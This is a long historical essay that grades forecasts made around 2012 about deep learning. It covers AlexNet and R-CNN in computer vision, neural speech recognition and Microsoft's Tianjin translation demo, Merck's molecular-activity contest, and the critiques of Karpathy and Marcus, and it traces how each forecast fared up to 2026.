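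Other vision researchers took it harder. In an interview with the conference newsletter CVPR Daily (2020), Pascal Fua of the Swiss university EPFL said that 2012 had felt like "a major tsunami". As a doctoral student he had heard that neural networks did not work, so he had ignored them and knew very little about them. He remembers LeCun and a few others predicting that classical vision researchers would be swept away. That forecast was about half right. Neural networks took over, but many of the researchers stayed and learned to use them, and in 2020 Fua's laboratory was still finding uses for its knowledge of geometry.

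Neural-network researchers had met with hostility until recently. In a prologue for a 2017 reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators around the time of their own success because, they say, it used neural networks and therefore gave no insight into how to design a vision system. This is the winners' account, and the referees might describe it differently. The reported objection was to the lack of insight, not to whether the system worked. The referees wanted to learn how to build vision systems from an understanding of the task, and a network that finds its own features from examples teaches an engineer little about that. Their complaint was fair given that aim, but it was a bad guide to which methods would recognize the most pictures.

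### How the three doubts fared

Sceptics had good reason to ask about detection. Contest pictures have one official label each, while a detector must find every car and pedestrian in a street and draw a box around each. Toronto had also won the contest's second task, which required a box around one kind of object, with an error of 33.5 per cent against Oxford's 50.0. That was encouraging, but the task was still easier than detection.

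Girshick, Malik and two colleagues at Berkeley answered the question with a system called R-CNN. An existing program proposes about 2,000 regions of a picture that might contain an object. R-CNN stretches each region to a square of fixed size, runs it through a copy of AlexNet, and takes the 4,096 numbers produced by a layer near the end. A simple classifier for each category uses these numbers to score the region, and a last step discards regions that overlap a higher-scoring one.

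The standard test was Pascal VOC, a set of pictures with 20 kinds of object. The score is *mean average precision*, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards a detector for finding objects without raising false alarms. These are the results on the 2010 version:

| Method | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Deformable part models, the popular hand-designed method | 33.4% |
| Hand-designed features on the same proposed regions | 35.1% |
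| Best earlier system in the comparison | 40.4% |
| R-CNN | 53.7% |

The second row is the most useful comparison because that system started from the same regions. The features were the main change, and the score rose by 18.6 points. So the sceptics had a clear answer to their question within thirteen months, which one of them had helped to find.

Improving detection took further work, however. In the 2013 ImageNet contest, which included detection for the first time, a Toronto entry scored 11.5 per cent. The winner, from Amsterdam, scored 22.6 with a system built largely on hand-designed colour descriptors, using a convolutional network only to rescore the results. R-CNN later reached 31.4 on the same test. A network that another group had trained to output the positions of boxes directly scored 30.5 per cent on the 2007 version of Pascal VOC, where R-CNN scored 58.5. A commentator in October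 2012 would have been right to say that AlexNet would transform detection, but that it would need ideas from the older vision research.

The result held up well when other teams tested and built on it, helped by Krizhevsky's decision to make his graphics-card code public. The Berkeley team trained its own copy of the network with different software and simplified some steps. The copy's first guesses were wrong 2.2 percentage points more often than the original's. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) started from the same architecture, examined what its layers responded to, and found versions that did better. The large majority of entries in the 2013 contest used deep convolutional networks, and at least five teams beat Toronto's 15.3 per cent.

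**Trust in the training method.** The sceptics never got the proof they had asked for. By 2017 Malik wrote that there was still no convincing theoretical proof that the method would find good weights, but he had stopped worrying because students and company engineers were getting reproducible results with it in many settings. This seems the right attitude. The doubt was theoretically sound, but it led to a wrong forecast because nobody could know how often bad local minima would turn up in networks of this size without training some.

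### A gelato on learning without labels

R-CNN also showed a way to train a large network when labelled pictures are scarce. Pascal VOC has too few to train one from scratch, and the usual remedy was to train on unlabelled pictures first. Girshick and colleagues instead trained first on ImageNet's labelled pictures, then adjusted the network on Pascal's. The adjustment alone raised its score by 8 points.

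In 2014 Malik made a bet about this with another vision researcher, Alexei Efros, who thought the labels were unnecessary. According to lecture slides from Georgia Tech, Malik would buy Efros one gelato if, by 23 September 2015, some method matched or beat R-CNN on Pascal VOC detection without any extra human annotation for pre-training. Few readings from these years are as easy to grade, because the bet has a deadline, a named test and a score to reach, and its ban on extra annotation rules out the obvious way of cheating.

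Efros tried to win the bet himself. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (2015), Doersch, Gupta and Efros trained a network to predict the relative position of two patches from the same picture, which needs no labels. In R-CNN, this network worked significantly better than one starting from random weights, and gave the best result among methods that used only Pascal's own labels. But Efros had to match the methods that also used ImageNet's labels. Two months after the deadline, *Unsupervised Learning of Edges* (2015) compared starting points for one detector. The detector scored 38.2 per cent from random weights, about 3 points more after learning to find edges, and 58.6 per cent after training on ImageNet's labels.

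Efros therefore lost the bet, although there seems to be no published record of whether anyone bought the ice cream. He was right about what was possible but wrong, by some years, about when. In May 2019 *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* reported 76.6 per cent on the 2007 test after pre-training without labels, against 74.7 after pre-training with them. The researchers picked the best architecture for each kind of training, so the networks were not identical, but they could fairly call it one of the first results of its kind. Someone probably met the terms of the bet before 2019, since it required only R-CNN's score and detectors had improved a great deal. Malik, who had underestimated neural networks in 2012, judged their next two years correctly.

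### "Simply by waiting"

The Toronto paper includes its own forecast. Its experiments suggested that the results "can be improved simply by waiting for faster GPUs [graphics chips] and bigger datasets".

The prediction that scores would keep improving soon proved right. Counting only entries that used the supplied data, the winning error fell from 16.4 per cent in 2012 to 11.7 in 2013 and 6.7 in 2014. The supplied data did not change in those years, so bigger datasets cannot explain any of the fall. Researchers also did much more than wait for better hardware. The 2014 winner, a Google network called GoogLeNet, used a new architecture that let it be deeper and wider without needing much more computation. In the 2017 reprint, the Toronto researchers credited the progress up to 2015 to better hardware, more layers and "a host of technical advances".

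The paper also includes a small test of the effect of more data. Pre-training one network on all 15 million ImageNet pictures, with an extra layer, cut its error from 18.2 to 16.6 per cent, a modest gain from roughly twelve times as many pictures. Faster chips and more data mattered enormously over the longer run, especially for language. The forecast has therefore aged well, although the word "simply" wrongly implied that they would be enough on their own.

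The paper also deserves credit for a less famous prediction. The team had not used unsupervised pre-training but expected it to help, especially once computing power allowed much larger networks without a matching increase in labelled data. This prediction, like the wider belief in unlabelled data, looked wrong in 2014 but right once large language models arrived.

### Whether the trend broke

In their retrospective, the organisers called 2012 a turning point. AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on the pace of technological change, compared the result with earlier progress. Its *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* finds a jump of 3, 4 or 6 years' worth of progress, depending on the measure of error.

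AI Impacts' method can be reconstructed from the winning error rates, which were 28.2 per cent in 2010 and 25.8 in 2011, an improvement of 2.4 points. At that rate, the error would have been 23.4 per cent in 2012. AlexNet's 16.4 was 7 points lower, equal to about 3 more years of progress. But a straight line is a poor model for an error rate, since getting from 50 per cent to 49 is easier than getting from 2 to 1. AI Impacts therefore also used the logarithm of the error, which suits an error that falls by the same proportion every year, and its reciprocal, which makes each further point harder to gain.

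| Measure of progress | Expected error in 2012 | Years ahead at 16.4% | Years ahead at 15.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 23.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Logarithm of the error | 23.6% | 4 | 5 |
| One divided by the error | 23.8% | 6 | 7 |

AI Impacts uses 16.4 rather than the more famous 15.3 because it took its data from Russakovsky and colleagues, who leave out entries that used outside training data when they compare the winners of different years. That is the right choice for a trend, though it makes little difference to the result, as the last column shows by repeating the calculation with 15.3.

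The baseline is a much bigger weakness. The contest had run only twice before, so the trend is a line through two points, and AI Impacts says that its shape is ambiguous. The organisers had also replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011, dropping some that were hard to locate in a picture, such as "New Zealand beach". If this made the contest easier, true progress between 2010 and 2011 was less than 2.4 points and the 2012 jump was larger than it appears, but if 2011 was just an unlucky year, the jump was smaller. With a baseline this uncertain, the difference between 3 years and 6 deserves little weight.

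The contests after 2012 are better evidence of a break. The winning error fell by 9 per cent of its value from 2010 to 2011. After AlexNet it fell by 28 per cent from 2012 to 2013 and by 43 per cent from 2013 to 2014. This faster pace shows that the 2012 result was more than a one-off gain. Part of the speed-up came from the reaction to the result, as people who called it a turning point in 2012 helped to attract more teams. The contest had 24 teams in 2013, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined.

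### Two years without headlines

General newspapers and magazines seem not to have covered the contest at all in 2012. A local or trade publication may have mentioned it, but there is no known coverage like that of the cat network.

The clearest sign is the ImageNet contest's absence from a New York Times survey of recent advances that had every reason to include it. The Times published Markoff (2012), *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs*, on 23 November, six weeks after Florence, and ran it on the front page of the next day's paper. Markoff wrote about Hinton's students and a different contest they had won in October, sponsored by the drug company Merck. For image recognition, he mentioned only a traffic-sign contest from 2011 and Google's network from the summer.

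Reporters probably overlooked the ImageNet result more because of what reached them than because they misjudged it. Google had announced the cat experiment, and the head of the company that ran the Merck contest publicly called that contest's result "breathtaking". The ImageNet result appeared as a page of scores and a set of workshop slides, and readers could see its importance only if they knew that the best groups in the world were getting error rates of 26 per cent.

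Companies noticed much sooner. Within months Google paid $44 million for a firm that Hinton and his two students had set up in order to sell it. In December 2013 the machine-learning blogger Mikio Braun wrote that excitement about deep learning had grown that year, and his examples were business news. *Mark Zuckerberg NIPS* (Braun, 2013) mentions Google's image search, the purchase of Hinton's firm, and Facebook's chief executive attending an academic conference where the company announced that LeCun would run its new laboratory. Reporters covering deep learning in 2013 had plenty to write about without returning to the contest.

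The earliest general article that clearly calls the result a turning point seems to be MIT Technology Review's *The revolutionary technique that quietly changed machine vision forever* (2014), which the University of Toronto's media page linked to on 10 September 2014. Its summary line says that computer scientists place the turning point in 2012, so the writer was very likely working from the organisers' retrospective, which was released on 2 September and uses the same phrase. A month later, *Helping robots see the big picture* (2014), a news feature in Science, said that deep learning had "transformed machine vision". By then almost every team in the contest was using convolutional networks.

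## Speech translation and a drug contest on the front page, November 2012

Markoff's front-page New York Times story on deep learning that November described two results from the previous month but left out ImageNet. In the Chinese city of Tianjin, Microsoft's head of research, Rick Rashid, gave a talk in English while a computer repeated parts of it in Mandarin. And a team of Hinton's students won a contest sponsored by the drug company Merck to predict how molecules behave. Markoff correctly presented both as products of one technique. George Dahl, who submitted the winning entry in the drug contest, had also worked on neural networks for speech.

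After these two results, neural networks transformed speech recognition, while in predicting the behavior of molecules they made modest but useful improvements.

### The part of the recognizer that changed

A speech recognizer of 2010 had three main parts. An *acoustic model* scored how well each short slice of sound matched each of hundreds or thousands of possible fragments of speech. A *hidden Markov model* combined the fragments into words, allowing for differences in speaking speed. A language model estimated which sequences of words were likely. The acoustic model was usually a Gaussian mixture, which describes the typical sound of each fragment as a sum of bell curves.

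Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, gave the shared view of four research groups, at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. In their systems the neural network replaced the Gaussian mixture and nothing else. For Microsoft's voice search, the network took in 11 consecutive slices of sound and produced a probability for each of 761 fragments. The Markov model needs the reverse, the probability of the sound given the fragment, which follows from Bayes' rule:

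p(sound | fragment) ∝ p(fragment | sound) / p(fragment)

Engineers divided each output of the network by how common the corresponding speech fragment was and fed the result into their existing speech recognition systems, which made the new method easy to adopt.

A Gaussian mixture assumes that only one of its components produced a given slice of sound, and it makes poor use of the neighbouring slices. A network can combine many detectors at once and learns from the neighbours too. Hinton and colleagues compared the two on five tasks:

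| Task | Errors, Gaussian mixture | Errors, neural network | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone conversations (Switchboard) | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
| Google voice input | about 16% | 12.3% | 23% |
| Bing voice search (whole sentences) | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| YouTube videos | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| Broadcast news | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

The network did better in every comparison, but the margin varied a great deal. On Switchboard, a network trained on 309 hours of speech did as well as a Gaussian system trained on 2,000 hours.

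The groups also tested how much extra data improved accuracy. Microsoft's researchers doubled the voice-search data from 24 hours to 48. When they used the extra hours only for pre-training, without labels, accuracy rose from 69.6 to 69.8 per cent. With labels it rose to 71.7 per cent, so most of the gain came from the labels, as it had with Google's cat network.

### Rashid in Tianjin

Rashid spoke on 25 October to about 2,000 people, most of them Chinese students. A large screen showed his words in English as he said them. Then he began to pause after each sentence, and the audience cheered as the system displayed a Chinese translation and spoke it in a synthetic version of his voice.

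Rashid explained in a blog post, *Microsoft Research shows a promising new breakthrough in speech translation technology*, that a neural network recognized the speech. Translation software then found Chinese equivalents for the words and put them into Chinese order. To create the voice, Microsoft had combined a few hours of recordings of a native Chinese speaker with about an hour of Rashid's earlier speeches.

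He wrote that neural networks had cut errors in arbitrary speech by over 30 per cent, from "one word in 4 or 5" with the best earlier systems to one in seven or eight. He called this the most dramatic change in accuracy since 1979 and expected more data to improve it further. He reported the figures honestly, but a 30 per cent cut matches only the best of the five tasks in the table, and the improvement on YouTube videos was smaller.

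The system performed much better in the demonstration than these figures suggest. Slides from Microsoft give an error rate of under 15 per cent for the technology in general and under 7 per cent for Rashid's talk. The company wrote in *Breakthroughs in translating speech from our research teams* (2012) that it had customized the translator for what he was going to say. Rashid did call it "a limited test", but neither his post nor Markoff's story mentions the 7 per cent or the customized translator. The audience therefore saw about half as many recognition errors as an ordinary user could expect.

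Some commentators also credited the wrong component. Language Magazine's *Microsoft Claims Interpretation Breakthrough* (2012) described the technology as "Deep Neural Net (DNN) translation", although the network did not do the translating. Opus Research's *Microsoft's Head of Research Showcases Speech to Speech Translation* (2012) identified the voice as the "secret sauce". Rashid had encouraged this view by calling the voice the most significant achievement. GeekWire correctly called the demonstration a potential breakthrough in speech recognition. Markoff was also careful, writing that deep learning had made the feat possible "in part".

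### From the lecture hall to the earbud

Recognition improved quickly after 2012. On a set of Switchboard conversations from 2000, the Gaussian system that Hinton and colleagues used for comparison had an error rate of 23.6 per cent, and their best network had 16.1. By 2017 Microsoft had reached 5.1. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues had measured professional transcribers at 5.9 per cent in *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, on the same kind of conversation, in which strangers discuss a set topic. The transcribers' error rate rose to 11.3 per cent when friends and relatives talked, so a good score on Switchboard doesn't mean that all conversation is easy to transcribe. Microsoft listed noisy rooms, distant microphones, accents and languages with little training data as unsolved problems.

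Rashid was clearly right that more data would help. In his better-known statement, about translation, he said he hoped to have systems "in a few years" that could "completely break down language barriers", and added that people might not have to wait until the 22nd century for a usable version of Star Trek's universal translator.

Opus Research turned the hope into a firm belief and based a sensible forecast on it. Its analyst thought production versions were at least three years away, and that translation would then become a routine feature of phone assistants. The timing was close, if slightly pessimistic. Microsoft released a preview of spoken translation in Skype in December 2014 and began adding it to the standard Windows version in October 2015, a few weeks short of three years after the forecast.

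By the autumn of 2026, anyone could buy earbuds that translated speech. Jewiss (2026), in *I Tested AirPods' Live Translation In Japan*, found that Apple's version worked in real situations and made no embarrassing mistakes, though it was neither perfect nor instant. In the *Timekettle LiveTalk AI Translation Earbuds review* (Jennings, 2026), a $129 pair translated very well and showed text almost at once, but took about seven seconds to speak, and background noise could slow it down. Egbon (2026), in *How do translation earbuds actually work?*, called the technology "far from mature" and told buyers to lower their expectations.

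Faster computers alone will not remove the delay. Japanese, for example, usually puts the verb at the end of the sentence, so an interpreter who starts early has to guess it. *EviSI* (2026), a proposal for grading simultaneous interpreting, describes how waiting makes the meaning clearer but leaves the listener further behind. Rashid had avoided the problem in Tianjin by pausing. Progress is also hard to measure, because good interpreters condense what they hear. In one example from the paper, human judges preferred one system, but another scored higher on a standard automatic measure.

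Rashid was right about how far the technology would extend, and it got there more than seventy years before the 22nd century. But his hope of completely breaking down language barriers in "a few years" was much too optimistic. In October 2026, Cervantes (2026) still opened a review, *The Timekettle LiveTalk earbuds can play audio, translate, and help you learn a language*, by asking "Is the language barrier about to be conquered?" and answered that we seem to be closer.

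### Fifteen sets of molecules

Drug companies can't test every molecule they might make, so they use computer models to decide which ones to try first. These models learn from molecules chemists have already tested and predict results for new ones from their structure. Chemists call the method QSAR, for quantitative structure–activity relationships, and it was not new. "We've effectively been doing machine learning in medicinal chemistry for at least forty years," the industry scientist Jon Mason said in LifeSciVC's *Cats And The Future Of Machine Learning In Drug Discovery* (2019).

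Merck opened its contest in August 2012 on Kaggle, a website that runs data-science competitions. PMLive's *First Boehringer and now Merck ‘gamifies’ clinical research* put the prize fund at $40,000. The best account of the contest is *Deep Neural Nets as a Method for Quantitative Structure−Activity Relationships*, a later paper by Merck and Toronto researchers, including Ma, Sheridan and Dahl. It describes the 15 data sets that contestants received, each covering between about 2,000 and 50,000 molecules. Eight recorded how strongly molecules acted on a biological target, such as an enzyme that HIV needs. The other seven recorded properties that affect what the body does with a drug, such as how quickly the liver breaks it down.

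Each molecule was represented as a list of several thousand numbers. A typical entry was the number of times an atom of one kind occurred a certain number of bonds away from an atom of another kind. Merck used the first 75 per cent of the molecules its laboratories had tested for training and the last 25 per cent for testing. This split is harder to predict than a random one, because chemists move on to new kinds of molecule, but it is closer to how a company would use the model.

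The score was R², the square of the correlation between predicted and measured values, averaged over the 15 sets. Merck's usual method, the *random forest*, scored 0.42. It averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the molecules. Dahl's team scored 0.49 by combining neural networks with two other methods, though the networks contributed most.

*Multi-task Neural Networks for QSAR Predictions* (Dahl, Jaitly and Salakhutdinov, 2014), written by members of the team, describes closely related networks. A single network learns to predict the results of several laboratory tests at once. All the tests share its hidden layers, and each has its own output unit. If a molecule has a result for only one test, training adjusts the shared layers and that test's output unit. A test with few results can therefore benefit from what the network learned from the others.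 The networks also used dropout, as AlexNet did.

### "Breathtaking"

Kaggle's chief executive, Anthony Goldbloom, told Markoff that the result was "really breathtaking" because deep learning had won for the first time, and on data where nobody would have expected it to. The first reason holds only for Kaggle's own contests, since the same article describes a Swiss network that won a traffic-sign contest in 2011. The second reason is better, because neural networks had a reputation for needing very large datasets and the contest data was fairly small.

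His colleague Jeremy Howard went further. BigDATAwire's *Data Athletes and Performance Enhancing Algorithms* (2013) reports that he discussed the contest in a talk titled "Deep Learning: The Biggest Data Science Breakthrough of the Decade". That judgment of deep learning has held up very well, but the Merck result was weak evidence for it. Both men also had a commercial interest in presenting Kaggle's contests as important.

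Merck's scientists were calmer. Ma and colleagues wrote that the improvement might not seem large, but they "felt this was an interesting result" because in ten years they had seldom seen any method beat random forests so consistently by such a margin. The improvement sounds larger in R², which rose about 17 per cent, from 0.42 to 0.49, than in the correlation, which rose 8 per cent, from 0.65 to 0.70.

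Markoff found it particularly impressive that the students had used no specific knowledge of how molecules bind to their targets. But none of the contestants could have used much, because Merck had disguised the names of the chemical features to keep its compounds secret. The result shows that the team had a better learning method than its rivals, but gives no evidence about whether that method would beat a chemist's knowledge.

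On 29 November the newspaper corrected the story, which had said that contestants analysed 15 molecules. There were 15 files, each with thousands of molecules. The corrected version still wrongly says that the students' software determined which molecule was most likely to be an effective drug. The software predicted laboratory measurements, and a molecule can do well on one of those and fail as a drug for many other reasons.

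### What Merck measured afterwards

In the follow-up paper, which appeared in 2015, Ma and colleagues asked whether networks could beat random forests without the rest of the winning mixture, and without an expert to tune them for each set. They chose one group of settings for all 15 sets. These are some of the R² scores:

| What the laboratory measured | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
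| How a molecule divides between fat and water | 0.685 | 0.822 |
| Binding to the orexin 2 receptor | 0.580 | 0.707 |
| Blocking HIV protease | 0.530 | 0.543 |
| Blocking the enzyme DPP4 | 0.232 | 0.194 |
| How much of a dose reaches a rat's bloodstream | 0.098 | 0.168 |
| Average of all 15 sets | 0.423 | 0.496 |

The network did better on 13 of the 15 data sets. The researchers had chosen the settings after seeing scores on these same sets, so they repeated the comparison on 15 others. The network again did better on 13, with an average of 0.411 against 0.361. The improvement was therefore real and fairly general, and the computer cost only about $4,000.

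For drug development the absolute scores matter more. The network's score for the rat's bloodstream was 70 per cent better than the random forest's but still very poor. Even models with an R² of about 0.3 can help chemists rank large numbers of molecules, so a rise of 0.05 or 0.07 is useful, but chemists still have to run the experiments.

Other companies were interested but wanted a larger test. In 2014, *Aiding Drug Design with Deep Neural Networks*, by Unterthiner, Mayr and colleagues, called the contest's data unrealistically small. The group, which included two researchers from Johnson & Johnson, trained a network on a public database with more than 1,200 targets and measured how often each method would rank a randomly chosen active molecule above an inactive one. Deep learning won again, with 83.0 per cent, but a support vector machine, a method from the 1990s, was close behind with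 81.6. The best of the commercial methods the group had rebuilt scored 75.5.

By 2018 Merck had years of experience with these networks. *Using Deep Learning to Predict Molecule Activity with Its Structure* (Ma, 2018), by the follow-up paper's first author, called deep learning "still an evolutionary solution" to this problem rather than a revolutionary one. It suggested that a revolutionary solution would match the quality of a laboratory measurement.

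That verdict still seems right for activity prediction in 2026. Neural networks are a normal tool for choosing which molecules to make and test, but companies still need to test them and run years of trials in people. Deep learning made a bigger difference to the related problem of predicting the shapes of proteins, where DeepMind's AlphaFold could learn from structures that biologists had deposited in a public database over decades.

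### "It scales beautifully"

Markoff's story also contains two general statements by leading researchers. One was LeCun's, that jumps in accuracy of this kind were "very rare indeed". He was right about speech, the ImageNet contest and even Merck's molecules, where the scientists who ran the comparison said much the same. But he was describing the past, which is easier to get right than a forecast.

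Around the end of the year, the machine-learning researcher John Langford called deep learning's progress in 2012 "a significant capability breakout", a rare event in research. He cited the Kaggle win, the adoption of deep learning for speech, support from industry and gains in image recognition. He concluded that the methods were worth investigating for real applications "with significant data". Langford deserves a high grade for that condition, because it fits the later difference between deep learning's results in speech and in drug discovery better than anything in the newspaper.

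Hinton made the boldest of the three statements. He told Markoff that the approach "scales beautifully" and that "basically you just need to keep making it bigger and faster", and it would get better. This forecast was among the most accurate readings of the period. Like the Google employee's blog post on the cat paper, it gave a reason that could have proved wrong. Networks kept improving as they grew, especially in language. Hinton was also right that there was "no looking back", since speech researchers did not return to Gaussian mixtures.

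But he left out that a bigger network needs more data to learn from. When Ma and colleagues enlarged their networks on the Merck data, the benefit soon levelled off. With two hidden layers, it began to level off at 128 units per layer, and they did not try more than four layers because the extra gain could not justify the computation. Google could use its existing recognizer to prepare 5,870 hours of speech for training, and its users produced more every day, while Merck had to run an experiment for every new data point.

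He said nothing about cost either. A $4,000 computer was enough for the molecules in the Merck contest, but applying his advice to language eventually took more money than any university could spend on a single network.

Hinton knew that the word "just", like "simply" in the AlexNet paper, left out a great deal of work on methods. In *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition*, a survey written a few months later, Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013) admit that the first successful recipe rested on "a lot of intuitive guesses". Training had been so slow that nobody could run enough experiments to find out which parts of the recipe mattered. Researchers had since learned that pre-training was unnecessary with enough labelled speech, and that the early layers worked better when they shared weights across nearby frequencies. Choosing the settings still took "considerable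 skill and experience".

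## Two lists from 2012 of what machines could not do

Hinton's advice to keep making networks bigger and faster met objections straight away. On 22 October 2012, ten days after the ImageNet workshop in Florence, the Stanford student Andrej Karpathy argued that nobody knew how to make a computer understand one funny photograph. Karpathy had interned with Google's cat team. In November, the New York University psychologist Gary Marcus argued that deep learning lacked ways to represent causes, grasp abstract relations and reason logically.

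Both men were specific, so their claims are easier to grade than those of sceptics who said only that deep learning was overrated. Machines have since acquired most of the abilities on the two lists. A model had reportedly explained Karpathy's photograph by 2023, and in the autumn of 2026 AI systems settled famous mathematical conjectures. Marcus's warnings about reliability have held up better than his doubts about reasoning.

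### Ten things to notice in a photograph

The photograph dates from August 2010. President Obama's trip director, Marvin Nicholson, was weighing himself in a volleyball locker room at the University of Texas, as Eversberg (2024) recounts in *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"*, and Obama jokingly put a toe on the scale. Karpathy (2012), in *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, listed what a viewer has to work out before laughing:

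| What the viewer works out | What this takes |
|---|---|
| Some people are standing in a hallway | Recognizing people and places |
| There are three mirrors, so some of the people are reflections | Telling a reflection from a person |
| One of the men is Obama | Recognizing a face from a few pixels, with help from the suits around him |
| Another man is standing on a scale | Inferring an object that hardly shows from a person's pose |
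| Obama's foot is on the scale | Understanding the scene in three dimensions |
| The scale will show too high a weight | Knowing that a scale measures force |
| The man on it doesn't know | Working out what he can see and feel |
| The number will confuse him, and people are sensitive about their weight | Predicting events and the thoughts that follow |
| The people behind him find his coming confusion funny | Reasoning about what people think of someone else's state of mind |
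| The joker is the president | Knowing how people of different rank usually behave |

(The first item is wrong, since a locker room is not a hallway. A grader who used the list as an answer key would penalize a program for getting the place right.)

The post accurately described computer vision in October 2012. Karpathy pointed out that in the main tests, programs labeled whole pictures or drew boxes around objects, and that work on poses and actions "only half works". AlexNet's win did not change this, because naming the main object in a picture does not require knowing what a scale does. In the index on his website, Karpathy recommends the post to people "who like to think that AI is anywhere close".

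### Which machine got the joke

Software could already recognize some faces in 2012, and captioning programs began to describe simple scenes in 2014. Machines could not handle the items about force, embarrassment and rank until there were systems that combined vision with a large language model.

DeepMind announced one of these, Flamingo, in April 2022. Azerbayev (2023) explains how it works in a Yale lecture called *Flamingo*. DeepMind took a network that had been trained to match pictures with text and a language model with 70 billion parameters. It froze both and trained new layers to carry information from one to the other. The language model makes up about seven eighths of the system, so text was presumably the source of much of Flamingo's information about scales and presidents.

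Azerbayev opened the lecture with Karpathy's photograph and returned to it after the results. In 2022, the blogger ironbar's notes on Flamingo listed an "obama dialog", apparently about the same picture, among the impressive exchanges people had shared on Twitter. Flamingo may therefore have done some of the things on the list within ten years of the post. But people choose which dialogues to publish, and a questioner who asks where Obama's foot is has already pointed the model to a detail the joke depends on.

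People usually say that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first to explain the picture, but there is little public evidence for this. In a Physics Forums thread started by jack action, *Can AI Truly Understand This Simple Image?*, one participant recalled reading that Karpathy himself had reported the success, but could no longer find the source. jack action then passed on a warning attributed to Karpathy that the picture, or something derived from it, might have been in the training data.

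If GPT-4 did explain the joke, it covered the middle items on the list at once, because any explanation of why the picture is funny has to mention the scale, the foot, the false reading and the man who hasn't noticed. But an explanation could be convincing without mentioning the mirrors or how presidents usually behave. No published test seems to have scored a model on the ten items separately, so the evidence supports at most a date of about 2023 for the joke as a whole.

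### Whether a famous picture is a fair test

The photograph was a fair test in 2012, but Karpathy's post spoiled it by explaining the joke beside it in ten steps. Other people have since copied both. A model trained on those pages could explain the joke perfectly without working anything out, and outsiders cannot check whether GPT-4 did so. Fortune (2023) quoted Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI, who complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about what was in the training set. Ilya Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, told the magazine that the secrecy was mainly due to competition.

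A model may not be able to recall a picture it was trained on. A participant in the forum thread explained that training keeps adjusting the weights to fit everything else, so the model can forget an unusual example. It is less likely to forget a much-discussed picture, because the training data may include the picture and its explanation many times.

Google DeepMind (2022) ran into a similar difficulty but apparently did not see it as a problem. Its announcement shows Flamingo passing the Stroop test, in which a person sees, say, the word "red" in green letters and has to name the colour of the letters. The caption adds that Flamingo also identified the test. A program that can name a psychological test has learned from descriptions of it, which makes its score harder to interpret.

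A fairer version of the test would alter the photograph. Someone could edit out Obama's foot and ask again why the people are laughing, and a model that still mentioned the foot would be repeating the published answer. A new picture of a different prank would also work. The forum thread began with something similar, a picture of a beach at sunset that stands in for the missing words of an insult. A participant wrote out the steps needed to understand it, much as Karpathy had for the Obama photograph.

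Google researchers used altered questions on a larger scale in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026). They collected 544 questions that are easy for people, starting from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 86 per cent when a model had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of the question. Errors of visual perception made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped with those much less than with text. Models may now be less reliable on the first five items on Karpathy's list, which ought to be the easy half, than on the rest.

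For an earlier study, *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, researchers at the Swiss university EPFL turned standard vision tasks into chains of simple questions. To find a sheep, for example, they divided the picture into a grid, asked the model which squares contained any part of the sheep, discarded the rest and repeated the process. According to PulseAugur's summary, *GPT-4o and other multimodal models evaluated on computer vision tasks*, the models performed respectably across the tasks but did not match specialized vision systems, and they were better at identifying things than at judging their geometry. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the scores are out of date, but the same weakness appears in the Google results.

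Making a joke was also harder than explaining one. *AI Humor Generation* (2025) describes a picture of a man with a very large forehead who is eating. GPT-4o identified the forehead but didn't pick it out as the funny detail, and its caption was about someone caught off guard in the middle of a snack. Karpathy's list doesn't quite cover this skill, because he had already said that the picture he discussed was funny.

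### What Karpathy thought was missing

The post also contains a forecast about method. Karpathy disagreed with people who thought it would be enough to gather lots more images, video and "maybe text" and run a clever learning algorithm. He thought "many crucial pieces of the puzzle" were missing, and asked how anyone could even begin to collect data that would teach a computer how a scale works.

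People had already written most of this knowledge down. Web pages explain scales, diets and practical jokes, and a language model learns about them by predicting the next word. Text was the most important item on Karpathy's list of things he doubted would be enough. But he was right that finding the right data "in the right form" would be a central problem, and new designs such as the transformer mattered too. This part of the forecast was therefore partly right.

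He was less accurate about embodiment. He called it a "seemingly inescapable conclusion" that "we may also need embodiment", meaning years of experience in the world and the ability to act in it. GPT-4, which had no body, explained the photograph, so embodiment was not necessary for that task unless GPT-4 was only repeating what it had read. Embodiment may still matter for robots.

"Really, really far away" is too vague to grade. GPT-4 came out about ten and a half years after the post. That is a long time for a doctoral student, but many people who agreed with the post in 2012 would probably have predicted a longer wait.

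### Causes, relations and logic

In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) restated his 2012 argument and expanded it into ten limits. Six develop the three original complaints. The other four are that networks are opaque, that they suit a stable world, that their answers are not fully trustworthy, and that it is hard to build robust systems with them.

His example for causation was height and vocabulary. Taller children know more words, and a network can easily learn that correlation. But he thought it less able to represent the reason, which is that children grow and learn words as they get older, without either change causing the other.

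Karpathy's photograph is a small test of this, since the joke depends on a foot pushing up the reading on a scale. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, failed another. In an essay for Nautilus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), Marcus describes giving it a story about a thirsty person with a cold who has accidentally poured a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies. If the report about GPT-4 is correct, a network could handle an everyday cause a year later. Discovering causes from data, such as whether a drug works, is a different and harder problem. Marcus's statement that networks have "no inherent representation of causality" is also about how they are built, so good answers cannot disprove it.

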